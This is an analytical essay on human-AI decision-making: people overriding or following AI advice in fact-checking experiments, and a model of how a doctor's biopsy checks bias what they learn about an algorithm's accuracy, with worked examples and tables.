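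In the first stage, people who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%. This near-tie hides two opposite results. When the AI's probability was close to 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, far better than the AI's coin toss. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI. The second stage, together with two benchmarks, gave these results:

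| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |
| Best statistical combination of both probabilities | 75.3% |

People who saw the AI's probability and made every decision did better than people without it, but not better than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI did better than either the AI alone or the people it assisted. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because a probability near 50% gives people little information.

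The bottom row shows an estimate of what the two judgments could achieve together. The estimated complementarity potential is about two percentage points, and dividing the cases realised most of it. Giving a supervisor the final say in every case realised none of it in the second stage.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People can respond too weakly to an AI because they trust it too little or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues separated these two causes by estimating how strongly each kind of evidence moved participants' answers. In a simple version of their model, each source multiplies the odds that a statement is true by its own odds, raised to a power equal to the weight the person gives that source. An ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1 if they are independent. The participants gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence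 a weight of 1.6.

Suppose half of all statements are true, the AI gives a particular statement a 90% chance of being true, and a participant's own search suggests 20%. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, so an ideal reasoner multiplies them to get 9 to 4, or 69%, and answers "true". With the participants' weights, the result is 39%, so the participant overrules the AI. Correcting only the weight on the participant's own evidence raises the result to 59%, enough to change the answer, while correcting only the weight on the AI leaves it just under 50%.

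In the full estimates, correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Participants' raw answers also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

Radiologists had the opposite problem in the earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. They gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87, close to ideal, but gave the AI only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. In Krass's interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring adds that the AI improved the radiologists' accuracy when it was confident and reduced it when it was uncertain. On average, the AI made no difference to their accuracy, although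 it outperformed about three quarters of them on its own.

A confident AI also made the fact-checkers try less hard. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. The dominance trap predicts this loss of effort, but the loss did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's probability lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated below 25%. Spending less time on a statement is reasonable when the AI is probably right, but participants were wrong to then overrule the AI.

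Lack of feedback probably does not explain this. Participants learned the truth after judging each statement, whether or not they had followed the AI, so the incomplete learning that de Véricourt and Gurkan describe does not apply.

The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people responded to its probabilities as they had in 2024, those who made every decision with its help would classify only 83.0% correctly. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. Even that small gain is uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

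### An AI that agrees when people feel sure

Designers could try to make people more willing to accept good advice instead of taking decisions away from them. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, start from the problem that an AI trained to be right where people are weak may make more mistakes where they are strong. If it contradicts people when they feel confident, they may lose trust in it and ignore it when they need help.

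In their model, people who feel confident keep their own answer. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability r:

r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI contradicts them).

Suppose people are right in 50% of the cases where they feel unsure, and the AI is right in 80% of the same cases. Suppose also that when people are unsure, they follow the AI at a rate r, equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. If the AI contradicts them in 40% of their confident cases, r is 0.6 and the team gets 68% of the unsure cases right. If it contradicts them in only 10%, r is 0.9 and the team gets 77% right.

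The proposed system uses two models. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers in cases where people are confident, and the complementary model learns the right answers in cases where they are not. For each case, the person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident. Amin and colleagues tested the system on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, simulating people's decisions from real data on their accuracy and confidence. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without help from the models.

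| AI that gives the advice | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between aligned and complementary | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switching system produced the most accurate team, but that team did not achieve complementarity, which means beating both of its members. The system would have been right 7.5 percentage points more often without the person. The complementary model did achieve complementarity, but its team was less accurate. Anyone who chose a system by complementarity would therefore pick the worse team. The comparison also depends on the researchers' decision to stop training the models early, at about human accuracy, so that people still had something to contribute.

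The experiment cannot show that agreement builds trust as the model assumes, because no one in it received the advice. In the model, the aligned answers never change a decision, because confident people ignore advice. These answers only make people more willing to accept the complementary model's answers later. People might trust the system less if they found out that it agreed with them for this reason.

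## How a supervisor learns about a machine that is checked only sometimes

The fact-checkers who overruled GPT-4o learned the truth after every statement. Doctors rarely get feedback on every case, because only patients who have a biopsy have a result to compare with the algorithm's answer. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model of this situation, a doctor whose algorithm is better than they are can doubt that forever, even with no prejudice against algorithms and an endless supply of patients.

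### The model, one case at a time

A supervisor decides a long series of similar cases, and in each case acting is right with probability p. The supervisor first gets their own signal, with known sensitivity α_H and specificity β_H, and then sees the machine's recommendation. The machine is one of two types, better (B) or worse (W), and its type never changes. The supervisor knows how accurate each type is, but not which type this machine is. Among cases with the same true answer, the supervisor's errors are independent of the machine's.

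Here, the machine is the "better" type if someone who knew its type would follow it in every disagreement, and the "worse" type if they would always follow their own signal. Someone who knew the type would therefore have no reason to mix the two judgments.

The supervisor's belief, b, is the probability they assign to the machine being the better type. In the biopsy example, p and r are both 0.1, and the doctor's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75. Let the better algorithm have 0.9 on both measures and the worse one 0.6.

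To decide on a patient, the doctor treats the algorithm as a mixture of the two types. Its expected sensitivity is

α(b) = b·α_B + (1 − b)·α_W,

and its expected specificity is the same average of β_B and β_W. The doctor combines the algorithm's answer with their own signal by Bayes' rule and orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least r. At b = 0.5, the algorithm's expected sensitivity and specificity are both 0.75, exactly the doctor's own. Above that point the doctor follows the algorithm whenever they disagree, and below it the doctor follows their own signal.

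The doctor may use both signals over a middle range of b before switching to the algorithm. If biopsies were a little more costly, so that r was 0.14, the doctor would rely on their own signal when b was below about 0.24 and on the algorithm when b was above about 0.72. In between, they would order a biopsy only if both flagged the patient. At r = 0.07, this middle range is almost the same, but a flag from either is enough for a biopsy.

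After a biopsy, the doctor updates the odds that the algorithm is the better type:

new odds = old odds × P(algorithm's answer, given the truth, if B) / P(algorithm's answer, given the truth, if W).

If the algorithm flags a patient and the biopsy finds cancer, the odds that the algorithm is the better type rise by a factor of 1.5, because the better type flags 90% of cancers and the worse type flags 60%. If the biopsy finds no cancer, the odds fall by a factor of 4, because the better type flags 10% of healthy patients and the worse type flags 40%. A correct all-clear also raises the odds by a factor of 1.5, and a wrong one lowers them by a factor of 4, but the doctor can check an all-clear only by ordering a biopsy despite it.

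If there is no biopsy, b does not change. This verification bias has two parts. The supervisor can observe whether the machine was right only by acting, and they update their belief only after acting. The abstract of de Véricourt and Gurkan's 2022 working paper mentions only the first part. The published abstract adds the second, which turns out to cause the harm.

Because the stakes are high, the supervisor also chooses whatever seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the algorithm. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises the paper for the journal *Management Science*, calls this behaviour exploration-free.

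### Ignoring the machine, or always obeying it

De Véricourt and Gurkan begin with two simpler supervisors whose behaviour does not depend on their belief. One acts only on their own signal but keeps track of the machine's answers. The other always follows the machine's recommendation.

The first supervisor learns how accurate the algorithm really is. In the example, this doctor orders biopsies for 300 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 75 have cancer and 225 are healthy. If the algorithm is the better type, it will have been right about 270 of the 300. The doctor uses their own signal to decide who gets a biopsy, so the checked cases include both patients the algorithm flagged and patients it cleared. For the same reason, the algorithm is as accurate in checked cases as in unchecked ones, both among patients with cancer and among healthy patients.

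The proof follows the log-odds of b, L = ln[b / (1 − b)], because each update then becomes a step up or down. The average step per case, or drift, determines where the belief ends up. For a machine of type Γ (either B or W), the drift under the first supervisor is

pα_H·[α_Γ ln(α_B/α_W) + (1 − α_Γ) ln((1 − α_B)/(1 − α_W))]
+ (1 − p)(1 − β_H)·[β_Γ ln(β_B/β_W) + (1 − β_Γ) ln((1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W))].

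When the machine is the better type, each square bracket is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is positive whenever they differ. When the machine is the worse type, each bracket is the negative of such a divergence. The belief therefore moves towards the truth in both cases, whatever the prevalence. In the example, the drift is +0.068 per patient with the better algorithm and −0.093 with the worse one.

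A supervisor who always obeys the machine checks only its flags. The terms for its all-clears drop out, and the drift becomes

pα_Γ ln(α_B/α_W) + (1 − p)(1 − β_Γ) ln[(1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W)].

This sum is no longer a complete divergence, and it can have the wrong sign. In the example, the first term is positive because finding cancer after a flag counts in the algorithm's favour, and the second is negative because false alarms count against it. With the better algorithm the sum is 0.036 − 0.125, or about −0.088 per patient, so a doctor who follows that algorithm becomes increasingly certain that it is the worse type.

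Which term is larger depends on prevalence, since sick patients produce the confirmations and healthy patients the false alarms. Setting the drift to zero gives a limit for each type:

p_Γ = (1 − β_Γ)·k / [(1 − β_Γ)·k + α_Γ·h],

where h = ln(α_B/α_W) and k = ln[(1 − β_W)/(1 − β_B)]. For an obedient supervisor, b goes to 0 if the prevalence is below the limit for the machine's type and to 1 if it is above. In the example, p_B is about 0.275 and p_W about 0.695. Between these limits the obedient doctor learns the truth about either algorithm. Below 0.275 they come to regard any algorithm as worse, and above 0.695 any algorithm as better.

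These limits don't depend on the supervisor's accuracy or the action threshold. A more skilled doctor therefore faces the same limits, as long as the better algorithm is still good enough that the doctor should follow it whenever the two disagree.

### Why false alarms weigh so much

A single false alarm offsets the evidence from more than three confirmed cancers, because ln 4 is about 3.4 times ln 1.5. That ratio is reasonable in itself, since both types catch most cancers, so a confirmed cancer does little to distinguish them, but false alarms are four times as common with the worse type.

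It also means the doctor's belief in the algorithm rises on average only if the algorithm is right in more than 77% of the cases they check. The better algorithm is right for 90% of all patients, but at a prevalence of 0.1 it is right for only half of those it flags. In 100 typical patients, it correctly flags 9 with cancer and raises 9 false alarms. An obedient doctor therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 nine times and divides them by 4 nine times, which lowers them by a factor of about 6,800.

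This doctor overlooks the other 81 healthy patients, whom the algorithm correctly did not flag. The worse algorithm would have raised 36 false alarms instead of 9. Most of the evidence for the better algorithm is therefore in the false alarms it avoided, which produce no biopsy results.

Medical statisticians coined the term "verification bias" for a related problem. In a 1983 paper that de Véricourt and Gurkan cite, Begg and Greenes wrote about assessing diagnostic tests when doctors verify the disease in only a selected group of patients. The better algorithm's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If only flagged patients had biopsies, a naive count would put its sensitivity at 100%, because missed cancers would never be found, and its specificity at zero, because every healthy patient in the sample would be a false alarm.

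The supervisor in the model updates correctly on each biopsy, using the right probabilities for a flag in a sick or a healthy patient. But they wrongly assume that cases without a biopsy provide no information.

### Four ways it can end

The full model combines the two simple supervisors. While b is low, the doctor follows their own signal and learns as the first one does. While b is high, they obey the algorithm and learn as the second one does. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that there are four possible outcomes:

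| Machine | Prevalence | Supervisor's belief b in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Better | p ≤ p_B | Rises and falls forever |
| Better | p > p_B | Goes to 1, the truth |
| Worse | p ≤ p_W | Goes to 0, the truth |
| Worse | p > p_W | Goes to 0 or to 1, each with positive probability |

The biopsy example falls in the first row. Suppose the algorithm is the better type and the doctor starts at b = 0.6. The doctor follows the algorithm until it raises a false alarm, which could easily happen within the first dozen patients. If that is the first flag they check, b falls to 0.27. They then go by their own signal, and each time they order a biopsy they also see whether the algorithm was right about that patient. After three right answers in a row, b rises to 0.56 and they start following the algorithm again. If the next flag is a false alarm, b falls to 0.24.

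The doctor's trust thus leads them to check the algorithm in the way that makes it look worst, and their distrust leads them to check it fairly. Neither state can last. In the long run, the upward and downward drifts have to cancel out. If f is the share of cases in which the doctor follows the algorithm, then

f × 0.088 = (1 − f) × 0.068,

so f is about 43%. The doctor and the algorithm disagree about 30% of patients, which means that the doctor overrules it in about 17% of all cases, although it is right in three quarters of their disagreements. Whether a team that behaves like this outperforms both of its members is a separate question.

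The doctor follows the algorithm less when the disease is rarer. In the table below, r equals p so that the switch stays at b = 0.5.

| Prevalence | Share of the better algorithm's flags that are right | Drift while the doctor follows it | Drift while they don't | Share of cases in which they follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | −0.134 | +0.058 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 50% | −0.088 | +0.068 | 43% |
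| 0.20 | 69% | −0.038 | +0.079 | 68% |
| 0.40 | 86% | +0.063 | +0.102 | Approaches 100% |

In the last row the prevalence is above p_B, and the doctor's trust no longer undermines itself.

With the worse algorithm and a prevalence of 0.1, the drift is −0.475 while the doctor follows the algorithm and −0.093 while they don't. Both push b towards 0, so the doctor correctly rejects the algorithm permanently.

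The fourth outcome requires a high prevalence. Suppose that 80% of the patients referred to a clinic have the disease, and that the treatment is so harsh that it is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 80%. About 86% of the patients flagged by the worse algorithm now have the disease, because most patients are sick. The drift is +0.084 while the doctor follows the algorithm and −0.202 while the doctor relies on their own signal, so trust and distrust both reinforce themselves. Early luck can decide which belief becomes permanent, and two equally competent doctors can end up certain of opposite conclusions about the algorithm.

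A supervisor may permanently adopt a worse machine, but they never permanently reject a better one, because a supervisor who has stopped following the machine still acts on their own flags and so keeps seeing how well the machine does. Someone who stopped acting altogether would lose this protection. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies a person who must repeatedly decide whether to take a risk, and who learns how likely the bad outcome is only by taking it. Even someone who experiments optimally, weighing the value of information against the expected loss from gathering it, may stop after a while. If the risk is in fact worth taking, a person who stops has overestimated the chance of the bad outcome and will get no further evidence to correct the estimate.

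Because of this lopsidedness, an outsider can learn something about a machine from its supervisors' behaviour. The special issue's introduction concludes that prolonged uncertainty suggests a better machine, and persistent overriding a worse one. It also treats unanimous beliefs within a team as a sign of a better machine. This makes sense if everyone on the team trusts the machine, since at a high prevalence only some supervisors would come to trust a worse one.

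I would not rely on these signals far outside the model, though. They depend on the supervisor knowing the two possible levels of accuracy, the machine never changing, and enough cases having gone by. In the example, about 50 patients are enough, at the average drift, for a doctor who starts at even odds and relies on their own signal to bring b down to 1% for the worse algorithm. Doubt that persists over thousands of similar patients would therefore be informative, but a prevalence close to one of the limits would make learning much slower, and a new version of the software would restart it.

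### When the supervisor mistrusts the machine

So far the doctor has had no bias against algorithms. De Véricourt and Gurkan add mistrust in two ways, one affecting decisions and the other affecting learning, with very different consequences.

In the first, the supervisor makes decisions by averaging two probabilities. One is the chance that acting is right given only their own signal, and the other is the chance given only the machine's answer and their current belief about it. They act if

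λ·P(acting is right, given own signal) + (1 − λ)·P(acting is right, given machine's answer and b) ≥ r.

A higher λ means more mistrust. The theorem covers any weight λ low enough that a supervisor certain the machine is better always follows it when they disagree, and high enough that a supervisor certain it is worse never does. The four outcomes and the limits p_B and p_W are the same for every weight in this range, and only the level of belief at which the supervisor starts or stops following the machine changes.

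If half of all patients had cancer and r were 0.5, for instance, any λ between about 0.29 and 0.62 would qualify. A doctor with λ = 0.5 would follow the algorithm once b exceeded 0.5, while a doctor with λ = 0.6 would wait until b exceeded 0.92. Both would still learn the truth. At the original prevalence and threshold of 0.1, no λ meets both conditions, so the theorem does not apply.

In the original example, the doctor could show a cruder kind of mistrust by relying on their own signal until they are 90% sure that the algorithm is better. This delays the first time they follow it, but in the long run they follow it in the same 43% of cases, because their belief still drifts at the same rates on each side of the point where they switch. If a hospital persuaded this doctor to demand less certainty, the doctor would trust the algorithm more for a while, then return to overruling it at the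 old rate.

The second kind of mistrust changes what the supervisor learns, because they give too much weight to the machine's errors. Each step down in the log-odds is µ times as large as it should be. Psychologists have long argued that bad events affect people more than good ones, and de Véricourt and Gurkan cite Baumeister and colleagues' *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001) as an example.

In the biopsy example, a doctor with the better algorithm stays in doubt forever if µ is no higher than about 2.63, but follows the algorithm much less often as µ rises, in 43% of cases at µ = 1 and only 11% at µ = 2. Above 2.63, the doctor overweights errors so much that even the fair checks that come from the doctor's own flags push b down. The doctor then permanently rejects the better algorithm, a mistake from which the unbiased supervisor was protected.

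The same bias can help when the machine is worse. In the clinic where 80% of patients are sick, an unbiased doctor may wrongly adopt the worse algorithm. A doctor who gives its errors at least 1.75 times their proper weight will not, because b falls even while they follow it. A doctor in that clinic who counted errors double would learn the truth about either algorithm, so one bias would make up for the other. But no doctor could choose the right amount of bias without already knowing a good deal about the algorithms.

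ESMT Berlin quotes de Véricourt as saying that mistrust "may not be the sole reason" people systematically override algorithms. The model supports this claim. It also suggests that an observer could not tell mistrust from incomplete learning by a doctor's rate of overruling alone, because a doctor with a high µ and an unbiased doctor facing a rarer disease can overrule equally often.

### Learning from the cases nobody checks

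A supervisor who saw the truth in every case would learn the machine's type, but that might require a biopsy for every patient. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the supervisor can learn it with far fewer checks, provided that the supervisor also updates their belief after each unchecked case.

To judge which type of machine they have, the supervisor asks how likely their own answer and the machine's would be, together, with each type. When neither the doctor nor the algorithm flags a patient, the doctor doesn't learn whether the patient is healthy. But this happens in 61% of cases with the better algorithm and 41.5% with the worse one, so it should multiply the odds that the algorithm is the better type by 1.47. When the doctor suspects cancer and the algorithm gives the all-clear, which happens in 21% of cases with the better algorithm and 16.5% with the worse one, the odds should be multiplied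 by 1.27.

These small steps add up because all-clears are so common. While the doctor follows the better algorithm, the unchecked cases add 0.286 per patient to the drift and the biopsies subtract 0.088. The total is about +0.197, so b goes to 1. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a supervisor who updates this way always learns the machine's type, whether it is better or worse and whatever the prevalence.

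The supervisor doesn't have to update perfectly on unchecked cases. In a further extension, each of these cases moves the log-odds by only a fraction ε of the proper amount, so the supervisor ignores them at ε = 0 and uses them fully at ε = 1. The doctor in the biopsy example learns that the algorithm is better once ε exceeds 0.088/0.286, or about 31%. Below that threshold, the doubt persists but is milder. At ε = 0.2, for example, the doctor follows the algorithm in about 75% of cases instead of 43%. The threshold is about 37% at a prevalence of 0.01 and 18% at a prevalence of 0.2.

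This result narrows the claim that a supervisor "may never know". Missing biopsy results prevent learning only if the supervisor also neglects most of what they could learn from the other cases.

A doctor could get much of that information by simply counting flags. The better algorithm flags 18% of patients and the worse one 42%, a difference that would be hard to miss after a few hundred patients. Nor is this a peculiarity of the chosen numbers. The drift of an obedient supervisor with a better machine is at least

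q_B ln(q_B/q_W),

where q_B and q_W are the shares of all cases that the two types flag. The drift can therefore be negative only if the better type flags fewer cases than the worse type. By the same reasoning, a worse machine can win a supervisor's lasting trust only if it flags fewer cases than a better one would. Wherever learning fails in the model, the two types differ in how often they raise a flag.

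The supervisor can use that difference only if they know the prevalence. A flag rate of 42% fits the worse algorithm if 10% of patients have cancer and the better one if 40% do. Biopsy results would help distinguish the two cases, since 14% of flagged patients would have cancer in the first and 86% in the second. The supervisor would then have to estimate the prevalence and the algorithm's accuracy together, which is harder than the task in the model.

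Extra biopsies would be an expensive substitute. To make the drift positive, an obedient doctor who still ignored unchecked cases would have to biopsy more than 28% of the patients whom the better algorithm cleared. That is 23 of every 100 patients overall, nearly all of them healthy. The extra biopsies would have to continue, because b would start to fall again as soon as they stopped. By contrast, a temporary remedy can work in a hiring model by Komiyama and Noda, which the special issue's introduction also describes. In that model, a firm underestimates candidates from a smaller group because it has too little data about them, and a temporary subsidy for hiring them can correct its beliefs. The doctor's error comes from a faulty way of learning, so more data of the same kind reinforces it.

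*Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao 2026) finds a similar remedy for people who learn from one another but see some kinds of decisions more often than others, as when a website displays purchases but few decisions not to buy. Under certain conditions, they can still learn the truth if they correct for the selection before they imitate anyone. A shopper who sees only purchases has to allow for the visitors who left without buying, much as the doctor has to allow for the patients the algorithm never flagged.

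In ESMT Berlin's summary, Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". A hospital might do this with a monthly report that shows doctors how many patients the algorithm cleared, how many of the cancers it flagged were confirmed, and how many false alarms it raised, alongside the numbers expected from a better and a worse algorithm. In the biopsy example, with a prevalence of 0.1, doctors who gave the unchecked cases even a third of their proper weight would stop going back and forth about the algorithm.

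## Whether learning explains why the team does better

De Véricourt and Gurkan write in their abstract that the findings "provide a novel explanation for human–machine complementarity". This claim is surprising because, in the model, a doctor keeps overruling an algorithm that is right in three quarters of the cases where the two disagree.

The published abstract does not define complementarity. The abstract of de Véricourt and Gurkan's 2022 working paper made the same claim, along with a more pessimistic one about "fundamental limitations in determining whether machines make better decisions than experts". The published abstract omits the second claim and instead mentions guidelines for fully adopting or rejecting a machine.

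To explain how a team beats both of its members, the argument would have to go like this:

1. The supervisor learns about the machine only from cases in which they act.
2. They may therefore never settle whether the machine is better.
3. As long as they are unsure, they follow the machine at some times and themselves at others, so both judgments keep shaping the decisions.
4. The team therefore does better than the human alone and better than the machine alone.

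The abstract and the proofs support the first three steps under certain conditions, but neither compares the team's losses with those of its members.

Doctors learn mainly from the patients they biopsy, although an untreated cancer usually comes to light eventually. Even if every missed cancer came to light and the doctor remembered what the algorithm had recommended, this would hardly lead the doctor to follow the better algorithm more often. A doctor who followed it would learn of the cancers it missed, but still not of the healthy patients it rightly cleared. In the biopsy example, the doctor would follow it in about 42% of cases in the long run, instead of 43%.

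For the doctor's doubt to be permanent, the algorithm must also be the better type, the prevalence must be low enough, and the doctor must ignore most of what they could learn from the unchecked cases. With the worse algorithm and a prevalence of 0.1, the doctor eventually ignores the algorithm for good, and only the doctor's own judgment then affects the decisions.

### Taking turns cannot beat the better member

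The step from joint influence to better performance fails because of an assumption in the base model, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call Substitution. For the better machine, it amounts to

P(cancer | only the doctor flags) < r ≤ P(cancer | only the machine flags).

A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when only the machine flags the patient, but not when only the doctor does. The doctor can never reduce the expected loss by overruling the machine, whichever patients she does it for. For the worse machine the inequalities are reversed, and following the machine's answer can never improve on the doctor's. In both cases the complementarity potential is zero, so no way of combining the two answers can beat the better member in expected payoff. This is an inference from the model's assumptions, since the proofs cover what the supervisor comes to believe, not how well the team performs.

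In the biopsy example, the better algorithm has a combined error of 0.20 and the doctor 0.50. The doctor follows the algorithm in about 43% of cases and their own signal in the other 57%, so the team's combined error is

0.43 × 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.37.

The covariance formula from Donahue and colleagues' model gives the same result. The doctor's belief about the algorithm comes entirely from earlier patients, so it is unrelated to whether the algorithm is wrong about this one. The covariance is therefore zero, leaving only the loss from relying on the weaker member, which is 0.57 × 0.30, or about 0.17.

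The team beats the unaided doctor, 0.37 against 0.50, but all of the improvement comes from cases where the doctor followed the algorithm's recommendation.

### Complementarity as lasting joint use

The claim makes more sense if complementarity means only that people and machines keep making decisions together. The names of the assumptions in the proofs fit this reading, because De Véricourt and Gurkan reserve "Complementarity" for a separate extension, in which someone who knew the machine's type would still want to use both answers. In the base model, one member could replace the other, and the model explains why this might never happen.

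In the model, a doctor can accept an algorithm's advice on some patients and reject it on others, year after year, even when the doctor's judgment adds nothing to the algorithm's. An observer may misread this pattern as evidence that each side contributes something the other lacks.

But joint use is weaker than complementarity in the usual sense. Hemmer and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of complementarity, the "quality of being different but useful when combined", and lasting doubt does not make a combination useful. When discussing why teams often fail to improve on their members, they cite de Véricourt and Gurkan's paper as an example of how hard it is to rely on a machine appropriately when nobody can check its decisions afterwards.

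Following the practical advice would also end the collaboration. If prolonged doubt is a sign that the machine is better, as the introduction to the journal's special issue concludes, a hospital that notices such doubt should rely on the machine alone. In the example, this would reduce the combined error from 0.37 to 0.20.

### A gain in raw accuracy

The learning supervisor can outperform both members in raw accuracy, but it does not in the original example. There the doctor always follows either the algorithm or their own signal, and the team is right about 82% of the time, which is more than the doctor's 75% but less than the algorithm's 90%.

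The result changes if the action threshold is 0.14 instead of 0.10. Over a middle range of belief, the doctor now orders a biopsy only if both flag the patient. In the long run, the doctor's belief is in this range for about three quarters of all patients. For roughly a sixth the doctor relies on their own signal, and for a tenth they follow the algorithm. For 10,000 patients, that works out approximately as follows:

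| Who decides | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 250 | 2,250 | 0.75 |
| Better algorithm alone | 100 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Learning team | 290 | 630 | 0.91 |

The team makes fewer mistakes than the algorithm because it avoids 270 needless biopsies, but it misses 190 more cancers. At a threshold of 0.14, a missed cancer counts about six times as much as a needless biopsy, so the team's expected loss is about 60% higher than the algorithm's.

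The doctor's uncertainty has in effect raised the amount of evidence needed for a biopsy. Benk and Miller (2026) warn that studies of human-AI interaction often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that anyone who calls people's decisions flawed must first define the best decision under a stated scoring rule. The same should apply to anyone who calls them good. The doctor in the model is trying to minimise the loss at r = 0.14, and by that standard the higher raw accuracy is no improvement.

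The gain also depends on which way the uncertainty shifts the doctor's decisions. At r = 0.07, a doctor in the middle range orders a biopsy if either the doctor or the machine flags the patient. This lowers raw accuracy because most patients are healthy.

### An average over machines of unknown quality

So far the comparison has been with a machine whose type is fixed. But the supervisor doesn't know the type, so it is fair to ask how well they do on average over the machines they might have been given. Suppose that half of all algorithms are the better type and half the worse type, with the original prevalence and threshold of 0.1. The combined errors in the long run are:

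| Policy | Better algorithm | Worse algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always follow the algorithm | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Learn from biopsies | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.435 |
| Know the type from the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The best case for the claim that learning explains why teams do better is a hospital group that bought many algorithms without knowing their quality. The group would do better if its doctors learned from their biopsies than if they all ignored the algorithms or all obeyed them. But no single team of doctor and algorithm does better than its better member. The group improves because doctors drop the bad algorithms and make some use of the good ones.

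The gain doesn't come from permanent doubt either. A doctor who also learned from unchecked cases would reach the last row's average of 0.35. With verification bias, the doctor gets only 0.065 of the possible improvement of 0.15. A hospital could probably get closer to 0.35 without any collaboration, by testing each algorithm on old cases with known diagnoses and then keeping or discarding it.

The result also depends on how common the better algorithms are. If they make up a share s of all algorithms, always obeying gives an average combined error of 0.80 − 0.60s, while learning gives 0.50 − 0.13s. When s is above about 0.64, obeying every algorithm, including the bad ones, leads to less error than learning about each in this way. Learning leads to less error than ignoring them all as long as there are any better algorithms.

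In the long run, the learning doctor also comes close to meeting the stricter guarantee in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, which requires more than an average improvement. The learning doctor does better than the unaided doctor with one type of algorithm and equally well with the other. In the earlier clinic where 80% of patients are sick, the doctor lacks this protection because they may permanently adopt the worse algorithm.

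The same arithmetic can describe real complementarity if the uncertainty is about patients instead of machines. Suppose a single algorithm is the better type for patients scanned on new equipment and the worse type for patients scanned on old equipment. Each group has half the patients, one in ten of whom has cancer, and the doctor keeps a separate belief about the algorithm for each group. For the first group, the doctor hesitates forever and the combined error is 0.37. For the second, the doctor learns to rely on their own signal and the combined error is 0.50. Across both groups, the team's combined error is 0.435, compared with 0.50 for either the doctor or the algorithm alone.

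This team beats both of its members. The complementarity potential exists only because the doctor and the algorithm are good at different patients. De Véricourt and Gurkan's base model treats all cases as similar, so a team in that model cannot beat both members. Learning determines how much of the potential the team realises, here 43%. A doctor who also learned from the unchecked cases would realise all of it.

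### Settling on the wrong rule

De Véricourt and Gurkan do analyse machines whose answers add something to the supervisor's, in an extension where the machine is either C+ or C−. The belief b is now the probability that the machine is C+.

Let C+ again have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, and let C− have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The doctor should then require both flags with C+ and accept either flag with C−. With the prevalence and threshold both at 0.1, the doctor switches between these rules at b = 0.5.

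The theorem shows that a supervisor with C+ learns the truth at any prevalence. With C−, if the prevalence is at or below a limit, p_C, the supervisor becomes wrongly certain that the machine is C+. Above that limit, the supervisor may settle on either the truth or the same mistake.

The limit comes from the average step in the log-odds of b while the doctor accepts either flag. Write α and β for the sensitivity and specificity of C−, and α₊ and β₊ for those of C+. The average steps for a sick and a healthy patient are

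s = α ln(α₊/α) + α_H(1 − α) ln[(1 − α₊)/(1 − α)]

t = (1 − β) ln[(1 − β₊)/(1 − β)] + (1 − β_H)β ln(β₊/β),

and when s is negative, as it is here, the limit is

p_C = t / (t − s).

In the example, s is about −0.173 and t about +0.047. Sick patients move the belief towards the truth, healthy patients move it away, and the two effects cancel out at a prevalence of about 0.215. At a prevalence of 0.1, healthy patients are common enough that b rises by an average of 0.025 in log-odds per patient, and the doctor drifts towards the wrong conclusion.

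Counting 1,000 patients shows why. C− raises 90 false alarms, and the doctor biopsies all 90 patients. C− also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, but the doctor biopsies only the 200 or so whom they independently suspect. False alarms are typical of C+ and correct all-clears are typical of C−, so among healthy patients the doctor sees all the evidence for the wrong type and only a quarter of the evidence for the right one. The results from sick patients favour C−, but there are too few to make up the difference.

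Once b passes 0.5, the doctor biopsies only patients whom both they and the machine flag. If the biopsy finds cancer, the odds that the machine is C+ rise by a factor of 1.5, because C+ flags more of the sick. If it finds no cancer, they rise by a factor of 4, because C+ also flags more of the healthy. Either result makes the doctor more certain of the wrong answer, so a doctor who starts out thinking that C+ is more likely will never find out that they have C−, at any prevalence.

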